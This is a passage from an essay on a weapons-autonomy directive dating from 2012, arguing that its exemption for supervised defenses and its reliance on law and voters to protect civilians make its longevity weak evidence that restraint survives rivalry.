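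The objection is strongest where people react too slowly, as in missile defense, and where the victims cannot punish the state. The directive largely avoids the first case by exempting supervised defenses from senior review. That exemption may help explain why the directive has lasted since 2012, and it makes its survival weaker evidence that restraint can withstand rivalry. In the second case, a rule that protects a hospital in a country with no American bases, few cameras and no powerful allies depends on law, conscience and voters, and it is the easiest rule for a government to give up if it believes its enemies have no such rule.
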